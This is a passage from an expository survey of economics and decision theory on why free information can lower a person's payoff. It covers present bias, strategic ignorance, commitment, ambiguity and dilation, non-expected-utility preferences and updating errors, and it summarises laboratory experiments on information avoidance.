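The on-path ranking doesn't use these new weights. Renou and Venel allow the original weights to follow this pattern, but only rescale them at later histories, so 1/4 and 1/4 become 1/2 and 1/2. Their ranking therefore reflects the tastes of the self who chose the source in period 1, and the self who uses the source in period 2 may disagree unless β = 1.

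Suppose source f reveals the state in period 3, source g sends one signal of accuracy 0.7 in period 2, and neither sends anything else. She faces the matching problem, which pays 1 for naming the true state, in every period. Just before period 2, her average payoffs over the remaining periods are:

| Whose weights | Periods 2 and 3 | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period-1 self, rescaled | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
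| Period-2 self | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The signals and beliefs are the same in both rows, but the period-2 self switches to g. Under the original weights, f is preferred at every history, whatever problem she repeats. The owner of f can imitate g by tossing a coin in period 2 and reporting the true state with probability 0.9 in period 3. Under the new weights, even if she always reports the true state, the imitation is right with probability only 2/3. f remains preferred to g in every repeated problem only if β is at least 2/3.

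To check whether every later self will prefer f to g, she can apply Renou and Venel's condition at each history with the weights she will have then. If she can't predict those weights, she needs a stronger condition, that the signals still to come from f dominate those still to come from g in every remaining period. Nested sources meet this condition, because f's signals always include g's.

With present bias, the right to switch can also lower her payoff. Without the bias, she could ignore the right, but now she can't rely on her later self to ignore it. In period 1, she values using f to the end at 0.625 but expects only 0.600 if her later self is free to switch, so she would give up as much as 0.025 to remove the right.

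Her two selves disagree about which source is better, but they agree on what to do with a signal. Each payoff arrives immediately and affects nothing later, so every self names the more likely state. Extra free information therefore can't hurt any of them here, though it can when an action is pleasant now and harmful later.

### Why refuse free information?

*Information Nudges and Self-Control* (Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues, 2022) studies a person who can consume something at date 0 and again at date 1. Each time she does, she gains 1 immediately and, with probability r, suffers a harm of C two dates later. We use the paper's numbers, β = 1/2, δ = 1 and C = 3.

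At either date, she compares a gain of 1 with an expected harm of (1/2)(3r), so she consumes if the risk r is below 2/3. Seen from date 0, consuming at both dates is worth

1 + 1/2 − (1/2)(3r + 3r) = 3/2 − 3r,

which is positive only if r is below 1/2. If the risk is between 1/2 and 2/3, she consumes twice although she would rather abstain twice. She would most like to consume today and abstain tomorrow, but tomorrow's self will want to put off abstaining too. If she doesn't know the risk, her expected risk takes the place of r.

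Suppose the risk is 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability, and she can learn which one only at date 0. Without the information, her expected risk is 0.7, so she abstains and gets 0. She still abstains if she learns that the risk is 0.8, but if she learns that it is 0.6, she consumes twice, which is worth 3/2 − 1.8 = −0.3. Free and perfect information is therefore worth −0.15 to her.

The usual proof that information never hurts relies on V, the best payoff at each belief, being convex. V is convex because the person who holds the belief makes the choices according to her own preferences. Here the later self makes one of the choices, according to different preferences. The date-0 self's payoff jumps from −1/2 to 0 as the expected risk passes 2/3, so her payoff isn't convex, and a signal that moves her belief across the jump can lower her average payoff.

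Mariotti and colleagues also let someone who knows the risk decide how much to tell her. In their example, the risk is spread evenly between some lowest value and 1. The date-0 self's payoffs are:

| Lowest possible risk | Told nothing | Told the exact risk | Warned if the risk is above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 0.2 | −0.300 | 0.117 | 0.169 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.044 | 0.025 |

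The warning is a garbling of the exact risk, but it is better in every row of the table. Someone whose risk is 0.6 consumes if she knows the exact figure, but abstains if she knows only that it is above 1/2, because her expected risk is then 3/4.

People heed a warning only if the average risk among those warned is high enough. If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 3/4, people would ignore a warning given to everyone with a risk above 1/2, because those risks average only 0.625. The best warning goes only to people with risks above 7/12, which average exactly 2/3, just enough for people to heed it. People with risks between 1/2 and 7/12 receive no warning and consume, although they would have been better off abstaining. Mariotti and colleagues prove that, whatever the distribution of risks, some warning with a single cutoff is best.

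### Can ignorance last?

Refusing information is harder when it stays available. In the example with risks of 0.6 and 0.8, suppose she could also learn the risk at date 1. Her date-1 self has no later consumption to worry about and would gain 0.05 from learning the risk, because she could consume whenever it is 0.6. Her date-0 self values this outcome at −0.2, which is worse than the −0.15 from learning the risk at date 0, so she learns it then.

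Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study a person who can sample free information over time but cannot commit to what she will consume or learn later. They model her as a series of selves, each responding to what the later ones will do, and assume that behaviour depends only on current beliefs. They find that she may stop learning before she knows the truth, and that every equilibrium in which she does so is better for all the selves than the one in which she learns everything.

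Suppose we change the example so that after each date there is another chance to consume with probability 1/2. She then expects one more date on average. Suppose also that every self who expects a risk of 0.7 abstains and doesn't look for information. If one self learns that the risk is 0.6, she gains 0.1 by consuming, but all later selves will then consume too, and she values each later occasion at −0.4. Learning is therefore worth (1/2)(0.1 − 0.4) = −0.15, so she prefers not to know.

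But if she expects the next self to learn the risk anyway, staying ignorant won't prevent later consumption, so she might as well learn now and gain 0.1. Both patterns are equilibria, with a payoff of 0 when no self learns and −0.15 when every self does. Ignorance can last in this example if the probability of another date is at least 1/5. Below that, she expects too little future consumption for preventing it to outweigh the 0.1.

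Kuehn and Wambach use a related idea in *Breakdown of Will and the Value of Information* to explain why people refuse free genetic tests. In their model, people develop strategies to counter their own inconsistency, and news of a serious illness can make these strategies collapse.

### Acting before the news arrives

A person who can't refuse information may still be able to act before it arrives. Brocas and Carrillo (2000), in *The value of information when preferences are dynamically inconsistent*, review this case along with strategic ignorance. They find that someone may make an irreversible investment she expects to lose money on, to stop her later self from responding to news in a way she now dislikes.

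For example, suppose an investment pays 18 at once with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise, and costs 10 one period later. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, investing today is worth 4.5 − 5 = −0.5. Tomorrow's self will invest if the expected benefit is above 5. Today's self wants her to invest only if it is above 10, because both the benefit and the cost are in the future when seen from today.

| News before tomorrow | Expected benefit after the news | Value of waiting to today's self |
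|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 0 |
| Weak | 3 or 6, equally likely | −1 |
| Complete | 0 with probability 3/4, 18 with probability 1/4 | 1 |

If she expects weak news, she invests today and accepts an expected loss of 0.5 to avoid a loss of 1. With no news or complete news, she waits. Each row of the table gives more information than the one above it, so more information first lowers the value of waiting and then raises it. Brocas and Carrillo, in *A Theory of Haste with Applications to Construction of Nuclear Power Plants*, find the same contrast between small and large flows of information in a more general model.

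The 2000 review notes that the same person may avoid a losing investment in one equilibrium and make it in another, depending on how far she trusts her later selves. It also notes that people who can learn only by consuming may abstain completely if they can't keep to moderation, even if moderate consumption would be better.

### When one person learns and another acts

Jakobsen (2017), in *Dynamic (In)Consistency and the Value of Information*, models the self who chooses a source and the later self who uses it as two people. The first ranks the sources, called experiments, and the second sees the signal and chooses from a menu. Both maximise expected utility, but their tastes and priors may differ. Jakobsen (2021), in *An Axiomatic Model of Persuasion*, calls them the sender and the receiver, and proves that the sender's rankings of experiments are enough to identify the tastes and beliefs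 of both. In principle, an observer could therefore detect a conflict between someone's present and future selves from the information she seeks and avoids.

The sender prefers a Blackwell-dominant experiment for every menu only if the sender and receiver have the same tastes and the same prior.

Suppose the sender prefers outcome m and the receiver prefers outcome k. The receiver can take m for certain, or choose a gamble that gives k in state H and something much worse in state L. Without information, the receiver takes m. If she learns that the state is H, she chooses the gamble and gets k, which is worse for the sender. So even perfect information can hurt the sender.

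If the sender and receiver differ only in their priors, perfect information is safe, because both will agree on the state and on what to do about it. Partial information can still hurt. Suppose the sender gives state H a probability of 0.5, the receiver gives it 0.7, and a bet on H is worth taking only if the probability of H is above 0.75. A signal that favours H and has accuracy 0.6 raises the receiver's belief to 0.78 but the sender's to only 0.6. The receiver then takes a bet that the sender considers bad.

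For a particular menu, Blackwell's order can still hold when later preferences differ from earlier ones. Suppose someone should save an unknown amount θ and loses (a − θ)² if she saves a, but her later self always saves 2 less than the best estimate of θ. Her expected loss is then the variance of θ plus 2². Better information that cuts the variance from 9 to 4 lowers the loss from 13 to 8, because the later self's bias adds 4 either way. The order holds here because she can save any amount. If she had to choose between saving nothing and saving a fixed sum, a signal could lead her later self to make the wrong choice, as it did with consumption.

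### Committing to a source

A person who expects to leave a good source too early could commit to it, for instance by paying for a long subscription that she can't cancel. This keeps her from leaving too early, but it also prevents her from switching when both her earlier and later preferences favor it.

To see the trade-off, return to the example where f reveals the state in period 3 and g sends a signal of accuracy 0.7 in period 2. Now suppose f may fail. In period 1, it announces whether it will reveal the state in period 3 or never, and the probability that it will is h. If f has failed, both selves want to switch to g. If it hasn't, only the period-2 self does. The period-1 self's average payoffs over the last two periods are:

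| h | Free to switch | Committed to f | Committed to f unless it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.625 | 0.725 |
| 0.9 | 0.700 | 0.725 | 0.745 |

Strict commitment is better than freedom only if h is above 0.8. A contract with an exit clause is better than either, but someone else must be able to verify that f has failed. Otherwise, the later self could claim that it has even when it hasn't.

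Sometimes commitment has only disadvantages. In the earlier example of two independent sources that each repeat their first signal, it keeps her from seeing the other source's signal and benefits neither self.

She also has to foresee the problem. If she wrongly expects to keep her period-1 weights, she thinks she will stay with f as long as it works, so she sees strict commitment as a pure loss.

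### Do people avoid information for this reason?

People do turn down free information, but they may have other reasons. In *Strategic Self-Ignorance* (2013), Thunström, Nordström and colleagues invited people in the Stockholm area to a lunch with a choice of two meals, one with 900 calories and the other with 490. The participants didn't know which was which. After they had each picked a meal, the 55 people in the control group were told how many calories each meal had. The 93 people in the treatment group could take either a sheet with this information or a blank one. Everyone could then change meals, and the researchers weighed the leftovers.

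In the treatment group, 54 people (58 per cent) took the blank sheet. Calorie intake among those who had first picked the larger meal was as follows.

| Group | People | Average calories |
|---|---|---|
| Control, told the calories | 36 | 558 |
| Treatment, everyone | 56 | 676 |
| Treatment, chose the information | 27 | 546 |
| Treatment, chose the blank sheet | 29 | 798 |

The difference between 676 and 558 is the best evidence that being able to avoid the information raised consumption, because people didn't choose which of these two groups they were in. The gap between 798 and 546 may partly reflect differences between people who take a blank sheet and people who don't.

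This is the opposite of Carrillo and Mariotti's model, where people stay ignorant to consume less. Thunström and colleagues make the same distinction. Their explanation is that people feel guilty about overeating, and not knowing the calories reduces the guilt. Without this effect, a present-biased person in their model would always take the free information. A single lunch also gives people little reason to protect a later decision, so the experiment is a weak test of whether people use ignorance to restrain themselves.

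The link to present bias is weak as well. The researchers estimated β from hypothetical choices between sums of money at different dates, and it averaged about 1, which means no bias. In the full sample, people with more present bias were not significantly more likely to choose ignorance, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. After the researchers dropped five people with extreme values, a fall of 0.01 in β was associated with a rise of about 8 percentage points in the probability of choosing ignorance. This result needs to be replicated because it depends on excluding five of the 79 people.

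Failing to get information doesn't always mean preferring ignorance, either. Christensen and Murooka (2019), in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, study a person who can find out how much self-control she will have, but doing so delays finishing a task by one period. They show that even when learning costs no money, she may keep leaving it to a later self, although she would like to know.

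*Information and Temptation* (2023) looks more directly at commitment. Its participants had decided whether to claim a bonus, and claiming it might have reduced a donation to charity. The researchers told them they could later find out whether it had, and asked whether they would rather not have that option. Almost half had preferences that implied they were tempted by information they didn't want.

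A person might want to remove the option because she expects to give in, or because she expects to resist and find resisting unpleasant. The kind of present bias discussed in this section predicts the first reason. In the experiment, only a small share of the tempted participants made inconsistent choices, and for the rest the effort of resisting was a substantial burden. People also valued commitment less when they couldn't avoid learning part of the answer.

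## What if the decision maker does not maximise expected utility?

The proof that free information never hurts assumes that the decision maker has a single prior, updates it by Bayes' rule and maximises her expected payoff. A decision maker with present bias still satisfies these three assumptions, but her tastes change over time. In this section her tastes are constant and she violates one of the three.

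### When either signal lowers the value of a bet

Someone tosses two coins, C and D, independently. C is fair, but nobody knows D's probability of heads, d. The decision maker can choose between 0.4 for certain and a bet that pays 1 if C lands heads and 0 otherwise. Before choosing, she can learn for free whether the two coins match.

She has no single prior. She considers every value of d from 0 to 1 possible and values each option at its lowest expected payoff across them. Economists call this the *maxmin* rule, and they call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves *ambiguity*. Without the report, C's probability of heads is 1/2 whatever d is, so she values the bet at 0.5 and takes it.

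If she learns that the coins match, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(C is heads | match) = (1/2)d / [(1/2)d + (1/2)(1 − d)] = d.

If they don't match, the probability is 1 − d. Since d can be anything from 0 to 1, the probability that C is heads can also be anything from 0 to 1 after either report. The bet is now worth 0 to her, so she takes the safe 0.4. The free information leaves her 0.1 worse off, whichever report she receives.

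Seidenfeld and Wasserman named this widening of a set of probabilities *dilation* in 1993. It can happen even when she knows something about D. If she is sure that d lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the bet is worth 0.2 after either report and she still gives it up. A narrower range does less harm, but if it includes values on both sides of 0.5, she would still give up the bet after either report for some safe payment just below 0.5.

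The report wouldn't hurt a decision maker who had settled on one value of d. With d = 0.9, for example, she would bet after a match and take the safe payment otherwise, for an expected payoff of 0.65. The maxmin rule produces a loss because it uses a different worst case after each report. The worst case is d = 0 after a match and d = 1 after a mismatch, and no single value of d makes heads unlikely after both.

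Worst-case reasoning doesn't always make information harmful. Rosenthal (2025), in *Prior-Free Blackwell*, studies a maxmin decision maker who observes how often an experiment produces each signal across a whole population, instead of a single draw. She keeps only the priors that fit these frequencies, so information can only shrink her set of priors. A Blackwell-dominant experiment is then always at least as good, and some pairs of experiments that Blackwell's order can't rank become comparable. In Rosenthal's example, an experiment sends signal 1 half the time in the first of three states and never in the other two. Doubling the frequency of signal 1 gives the exact share of the population in the first state, although a single draw often doesn't reveal whether the state is the first.

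### At the start, later or both

If we take the state to be the results of both tosses, the match report is an ordinary experiment, and it Blackwell-dominates having no information. Suppose the decision maker chooses between the bet and the safe 0.4 at the end of period 2 and correctly foresees her choice. Source g sends nothing. The table shows three versions of source f.

| What f sends | f and g at the start | f and g after period 1 |
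|---|---|---|
| The match report, in period 1 | 0.40 and 0.50 | 0.40 and 0.40 |
| The match report, in period 2 | 0.40 and 0.50 | 0.40 and 0.50 |
| In period 2, either C itself or the match report; a fair toss in period 1 settles which | 0.55 and 0.50 | 0.70 and 0.50 if C is coming, 0.40 and 0.50 if the report is coming |

An expected-utility maximiser would find f at least as good as g everywhere in this table. In the first row, the maxmin decision maker rejects f only at the start, because g can no longer help once the report has arrived. In the second row, she rejects f at both dates. In the third, she accepts f at the start, since she may learn C itself, but wants to leave it if she finds out that the match report is coming.

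The result in the third row depends on the size of the safe payment. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.4, f would be worth 0.325 at the start, against 0.5 for g. So if the ranking has to hold for every decision problem, f fails at the start in all three rows.

### Three responses

One response is to make a plan before the report and keep to it. The best plan at that point is to bet whatever the report turns out to be, which is worth 0.5. A *resolute* person carries out this plan, so the report does her no harm. But after the report, she has to choose a bet she now values at 0 over a safe 0.4.

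A *sophisticated* person instead predicts what she will want later and works backwards. She knows she would give up the bet after either report, so she refuses the report and would pay up to 0.1 to avoid it. Siniscalchi's 2011 paper gives axioms for this kind of planning and finds that it creates a trade-off between information and commitment. If she could commit to the bet in advance, she could safely accept the report.

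*Consequentialism* requires later choices to depend only on what can still happen, and *dynamic consistency* requires them to follow the original plan. Galanis notes that ambiguity-sensitive preferences must violate one or the other. A resolute person violates consequentialism, since her bet depends on an earlier plan, while a sophisticated person violates dynamic consistency and avoids situations in which this would leave her worse off.

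The third response is to restrict the set of priors so that no conflict arises. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed in 2003 that the set should be *rectangular*. A rectangular set contains every prior formed by combining probabilities she considers possible for the reports with beliefs she considers possible after each report. Her worst case at the start is then built from her worst cases after each report, so they can't conflict.

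Her set of priors in the coin example isn't rectangular, because a probability of 0 after a match always goes with a probability of 1 after a mismatch. If she adds the missing combinations, one of them gives heads a probability of 0 after either report. The bet is then worth 0 from the start, and she takes the safe payment with or without the report. This removes the conflict, but she now treats a coin she knows is fair as if it might never land heads. If she removes priors instead, the set becomes rectangular only when a single value of d is left, and then there is no ambiguity.

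### Does accepting information change her beliefs?

In *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, Hill (2020) argues that a well-known example in which a decision maker refuses information rests on a mistake about what she expects to learn. In the example, an investor can bet on the results of a drug trial. The probability of a regular result is 1/3, but she doesn't know how the other 2/3 divides between good and bad. Each winning bet pays $10 million.

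| Bet | Regular | Good | Bad | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Good | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Regular or bad | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| Good or bad | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

She prefers the first bet to the second and the fourth to the third because she likes known probabilities. No single prior can produce both preferences. Daniel Ellsberg described this pattern in 1961, using an urn instead of a drug trial.

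Now suppose she must choose between the last two bets and can first learn whether the result is bad. If it is bad, both bets pay 10. If it isn't, she faces the same choice as between the first two bets and picks "regular". So with the information she ends up with "regular or bad", which she values at 3.33, instead of "good or bad", which she values at 6.67. She foresees this and refuses the information.

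Hill replies that this calculation uses the same initial beliefs whether or not she accepts. Dynamic consistency requires her present preferences to fit those she expects to have after the news she is actually expecting. Hill proves that a dynamically consistent investor who expects to learn only whether the result is bad must have a rectangular set of priors. No such set produces the Ellsberg pattern, so if her preferences follow that pattern, she must have been expecting to learn something else. Accepting the offer changes what she expects to learn, so it may also change her present beliefs. Hill compares this to insurance, where buying a policy can change the probability of damage, so each choice needs its own probability.

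Hill then proves that, for a dynamically consistent maxmin decision maker, information has a non-negative value in every decision problem if and only if the set of priors she holds just after accepting it lies inside the set she would hold just after refusing it. If the investor already expects to learn whether the result is regular, and the report on bad results comes in addition, her set satisfies this condition and she always accepts. If the report on bad results replaces the one she was expecting, her set can become wider. In Hill's numbers, she then thinks that a bad result has a probability between 1/5 and 3/5, and that a regular one has a probability of at least 1/3 if the result isn't bad. The lowest probability of a regular result is then (2/5)(1/3) = 2/15, so the value of the bet on regular falls from 3.33 to 1.33. Hill concludes that she turns down information only when accepting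 it means losing other information she had expected.

This works well for the investor but less well for the two coins, where she wasn't expecting any other report. Hill's results imply that if she accepts the match report, she must either have a single value of d or doubt that C is fair. A promise to compare D with C can't make her sure what D will do. Hill shows that ambiguity doesn't force anyone to refuse information, but the change of belief that would make her accept it here is hard to justify.

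### Risk preferences without independence

Information can also be unwelcome when the decision maker knows all the probabilities. Suppose two options differ only if some event E occurs. The *independence axiom* of expected utility theory requires her to rank them by what they offer if E occurs, and to ignore what they both offer otherwise.

Peter Wakker showed in 1988 why people who violate the axiom may refuse information. Ye sets out the argument in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*. Suppose a decision maker judges a plan in advance only by what it yields in each state. She strictly prefers "a if E, otherwise c" to "b if E, otherwise c", but if she learned that E is true, she would strictly prefer b to a and choose b. If she investigates E first, she ends up with "b if E, otherwise c". If she doesn't, she can have "a if E, otherwise c". She therefore strictly prefers not to investigate.

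The argument works this simply only if both preferences are strict. If she is indifferent between the two plans in advance but strictly prefers b to a after learning E, it follows only that she is indifferent about investigating.

Ye uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility to illustrate the problem. In this theory, the decision maker values a gamble by starting with its worst payoff and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. Here the weight is the square of the probability, so she gives unlikely improvements less weight than an expected-utility maximiser would.

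| | Probability 1/6 | Probability 1/3 | Probability 1/2 | Value now | Value if the third state is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| Gamble 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.22 |

The value of gamble 1 now, for example, is 0 + (1/2)² + (1/6)² = 0.28. She prefers gamble 1 now, but would choose gamble 2 if she learned that the third state was not the actual one. In the third state both gambles pay 0. Looking first therefore gives her gamble 2's payoffs in every state, which she now values at 0.14 less than gamble 1's. An expected-utility maximiser would choose gamble 2 with or without the information.

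People who don't maximise expected utility can also welcome all information. *Preference for Information and Dynamic Consistency* (Grant, Kajii and Polak, 2000) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a dynamically consistent person always to prefer more informative signals, when nobody else's choices are involved. These conditions don't imply independence, *reduction* (caring only about the overall probabilities of the outcomes, not about when uncertainty resolves) or *recursivity* (valuing a multi-stage gamble by working back from the last stage).

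This is compatible with Wakker's argument. Someone who violates independence in the way he describes, and still welcomes all information, must violate one of his other premises. For instance, she may stick to her original choice after learning E, or care about when she gets the news as well as the payoffs.

### More evidence for the resolute

Ye uses the first of these departures to defend a general principle about evidence. Suppose a person can choose, at negligible cost, between two experiments before making a decision, and one is more informative in Blackwell's sense, meaning that the other is a garbling of it. Suppose she is also certain that, whichever experiment she performs, she will follow the plan that was best beforehand among the plans it makes available. Then she should weakly prefer the more informative experiment.

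In this argument, a plan is defined by how often it leads to each action in each state. By the simulation argument behind Blackwell's theorem, every plan available with a less informative experiment is also available with a more informative one, which in some problems allows further plans. If the decision maker judges plans by the standards she had beforehand, the best plan in the larger set can't be worse than the best in the smaller one.

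This argument does not depend on expected utility or Bayes' rule. For theories that only divide options into acceptable and unacceptable, Ye assumes that an acceptable option stays acceptable when other options are removed. Most alternatives to expected utility satisfy this condition, but some versions of regret theory don't.

Critics of resoluteness object that it can require people to act against their own preferences. After the match report, a resolute person takes a bet that she considers worthless, and critics ask why her earlier plan should bind her if she no longer likes it. Defenders answer that flexibility leads sophisticated people to turn down free information and do worse by their own initial standards. Buchak has suggested that the dispute depends on whether an agent is a series of selves with separate interests or one person who extends over time.

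Ye doesn't take sides, and the principle applies only to people who are certain that they will be resolute, perhaps because they have a device that carries out the plan for them. This makes it easier to accept but less useful, because it doesn't cover someone who expects to reconsider, and she is the one for whom free information is risky. It also supports only the ex-ante ranking, because it compares all plans by the standards the decision maker holds before the first signal. If her standards change after a signal, she may still prefer another source from then on.

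### Errors in updating

A person who maximises expected payoff can also lose from free information if she updates her beliefs incorrectly. Ye discusses an example from the philosophical literature in which the hand of an unmarked clock points in one of four equally likely directions, numbered 1 to 4 around the dial. Looking from a distance rules out only the direction opposite the true one, so if the hand points to 1, she learns that it points to 4, 1 or 2.

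She can bet that the number is even or that it is odd. Either bet pays 0.4 if she is right and loses 0.6 if she is wrong. Without looking, she expects to lose 0.1 on either bet, so she declines both. If the hand points to 1, looking leaves her with three possible numbers, two of which are even. She gives "even" a probability of 2/3 and bets on even, expecting to gain about 0.07. But the number is odd, so she loses 0.6. The same thing happens in the other three positions, so looking guarantees a loss.

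She wrongly treats the three remaining numbers as equally likely. If the hand had pointed to 2, she would have learned "1, 2 or 3" instead, so from "4, 1 or 2" she should conclude that it points to 1. Some philosophers hold that people can't always tell what their evidence is. If so, she may be unable to draw this conclusion. Ye cites a rule by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, under which she conditions on the fact that she updated on this evidence, and not just on its content. Under this rule, her later choices agree with her original plan.

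Other errors are more systematic, such as underreacting to every signal. One person may count evidence at half strength, so if a signal should multiply the odds of a state by 9, she multiplies them by 3, the square root of 9. Another may always move halfway from her prior to the correct posterior.

These two rules differ when signals arrive one at a time. Suppose two states are equally likely, and two independent signals, each with accuracy 3/4, favour the same state. The correct belief in that state is 0.9. The person who counts evidence at half strength reaches 0.75 whether she sees the signals together or one after the other. The person who moves halfway to the Bayesian update reaches 0.70 if she sees them together and about 0.73 if she sees them one after the other.

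Economists call an updating rule *divisible* if the way signals are grouped does not affect the resulting belief. In *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, Yang and Yang (2026) study rules that systematically distort the correct posterior, in a way that may depend on the prior. They show that, among these rules, only divisible ones allow a ranking of experiments that can be described equivalently by value or by information, as in Blackwell's theorem, and that compares all the experiments Blackwell's order compares. Divisible rules are exactly those that become Bayes' rule after a continuous and reversible relabelling of beliefs.

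Even so, people with divisible rules may not always benefit from better information, because the value in Yang and Yang's ranking need not be a person's actual expected payoff. Suppose the person who counts evidence at half strength starts from even odds between H and L. She can take a bet that pays 1 in state H and loses 2 in state L, so she accepts when her belief in H is above 2/3.

| Correct belief in H | Her belief in H | Does she bet? | True expected payoff of the bet |
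|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | No | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | Yes | 0.85 |

A signal of accuracy 0.85 favours H half the time. She bets when it does, so her expected payoff is 0.275. Suppose that a favourable signal comes with a further report, which moves the correct belief to 0.75 or 0.95 with equal probability. The signal and report together are more informative than the signal alone, but she wrongly declines the bet at 0.75, and her expected payoff falls to about 0.21. Someone who used Bayes' rule would bet in both cases and still get 0.275.

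### What people do in experiments

Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested the two-coin example almost directly. They recruited 91 Princeton undergraduates and excluded from the analysis two who had repeatedly chosen clearly worse options. Participants valued a bet that paid $20 if a ball drawn from an urn with equal numbers of two colours had the colour they picked. They then received a message naming the ball's colour and valued a bet of the same kind again. A chip drawn from a bag of unknown composition, which played the role of coin D, determined whether the message was true.

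The researchers also measured each person's attitude to ambiguity by comparing how much that person valued bets on urns with known and unknown contents. If people update a set of priors in the usual way, everyone averse to ambiguity should have valued the bet less after the message, whatever it was.

| Attitude to ambiguity | People | Valued the bet less | No change | Valued the bet more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
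| Averse | 35 | 31% | 57% | 11% |
| Neutral | 37 | 3% | 68% | 30% |
| Seeking | 17 | 12% | 29% | 59% |

Most ambiguity-averse people didn't react. When the researchers asked how much the message itself was worth to them, about half gave an answer consistent with zero, and 37 per cent would have paid to avoid it. The increase among ambiguity-seeking people fits the theory, but there were only 17 of them. The researchers also used the same answer to classify people and to measure their reaction, so an error in it could make someone look both ambiguity-seeking and responsive. The published version, *Ambiguous information and dilation* (2023), reports the same pattern for both groups.

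Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest two explanations. People may choose the best plan before the message arrives and then carry it out, as a resolute person would. Or they may update in the usual way but ignore messages that would only make them worse off. Both fit the reactions of the two groups, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

In *A Test of Information Aversion*, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020) obtained a different result with information that was certainly true. Their 115 participants in Heidelberg bet on balls drawn from two boxes with the same description. Each box held five green balls marked 1, five blue balls marked 2, and eleven others that were either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4, in unknown proportions. One bet paid 10 euros for a 1 or 2, the other paid 10 euros for a 3 or 4, and a losing bet paid 4 euros.

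Without more information, the chances of winning are known to be 10/21 and 11/21. If the ball is green, its number is 1 or 3, and the probability of a 3 could be anything from 0 to 11/16. Learning the colour rules out half the numbers but makes the chance of winning ambiguous.

Participants chose one bet for each box. For the second box, they knew the colour of the drawn ball, and every payoff was 0.50 euros higher. They then chose between their two bets. Seventy-one of them (61.7 per cent) picked the bet without the colour and gave up the extra money. Under the maxmin rule, someone who thinks that between four and seven of the eleven balls are green would need at least 0.48 euros extra to choose the bet with the colour. Someone who considers every proportion possible would need about 1.27 euros.

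Of those who gave up the money, 42 per cent were ambiguity averse, compared with 20 per cent of the others. But 37 of the 71 who gave it up had made ambiguity-neutral choices elsewhere in the experiment, and under the theory they had no reason to pay. The experimenters also announced the colour before anyone made a decision, so nobody could avoid hearing it. Participants were actually choosing between a bet with known chances and one with unknown chances. Treating this choice as a refusal of information assumes that they saw the two boxes as otherwise identical, though their estimates of the boxes' contents gave no significant evidence against this assumption.

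Pasichnichenko and Kops's published article, *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion*, attributes the negative value to the loss of a hedge. A bet on 3 or 4 wins with the same probability however the eleven balls are divided, but learning the ball's colour removes this protection. The article also reports that neither a dislike of complexity nor information of ambiguous reliability can reproduce its results. The finding about reliability is consistent with Shishkin and Ortoleva's experiment, in which the message might have been false and most people ignored it. People may find it easier to ignore a message that could be false than a known fact about the ball that decides the payoff.

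Whether people keep to their plans is a separate question. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) tests both principles, and Shishkin and Ortoleva cite an earlier version as finding more support for consequentialism than for dynamic consistency. The Heidelberg data also favour consequentialism among ambiguity-averse people. Of all participants, 64 per cent bet on the same pair of numbers with and without the colour, as dynamic consistency requires. Among the ambiguity-averse, 51 per cent changed their bet, compared with 28 per cent of the others. So about half of the people whom dilation could hurt didn't behave as Ye's principle requires, at least in this test.
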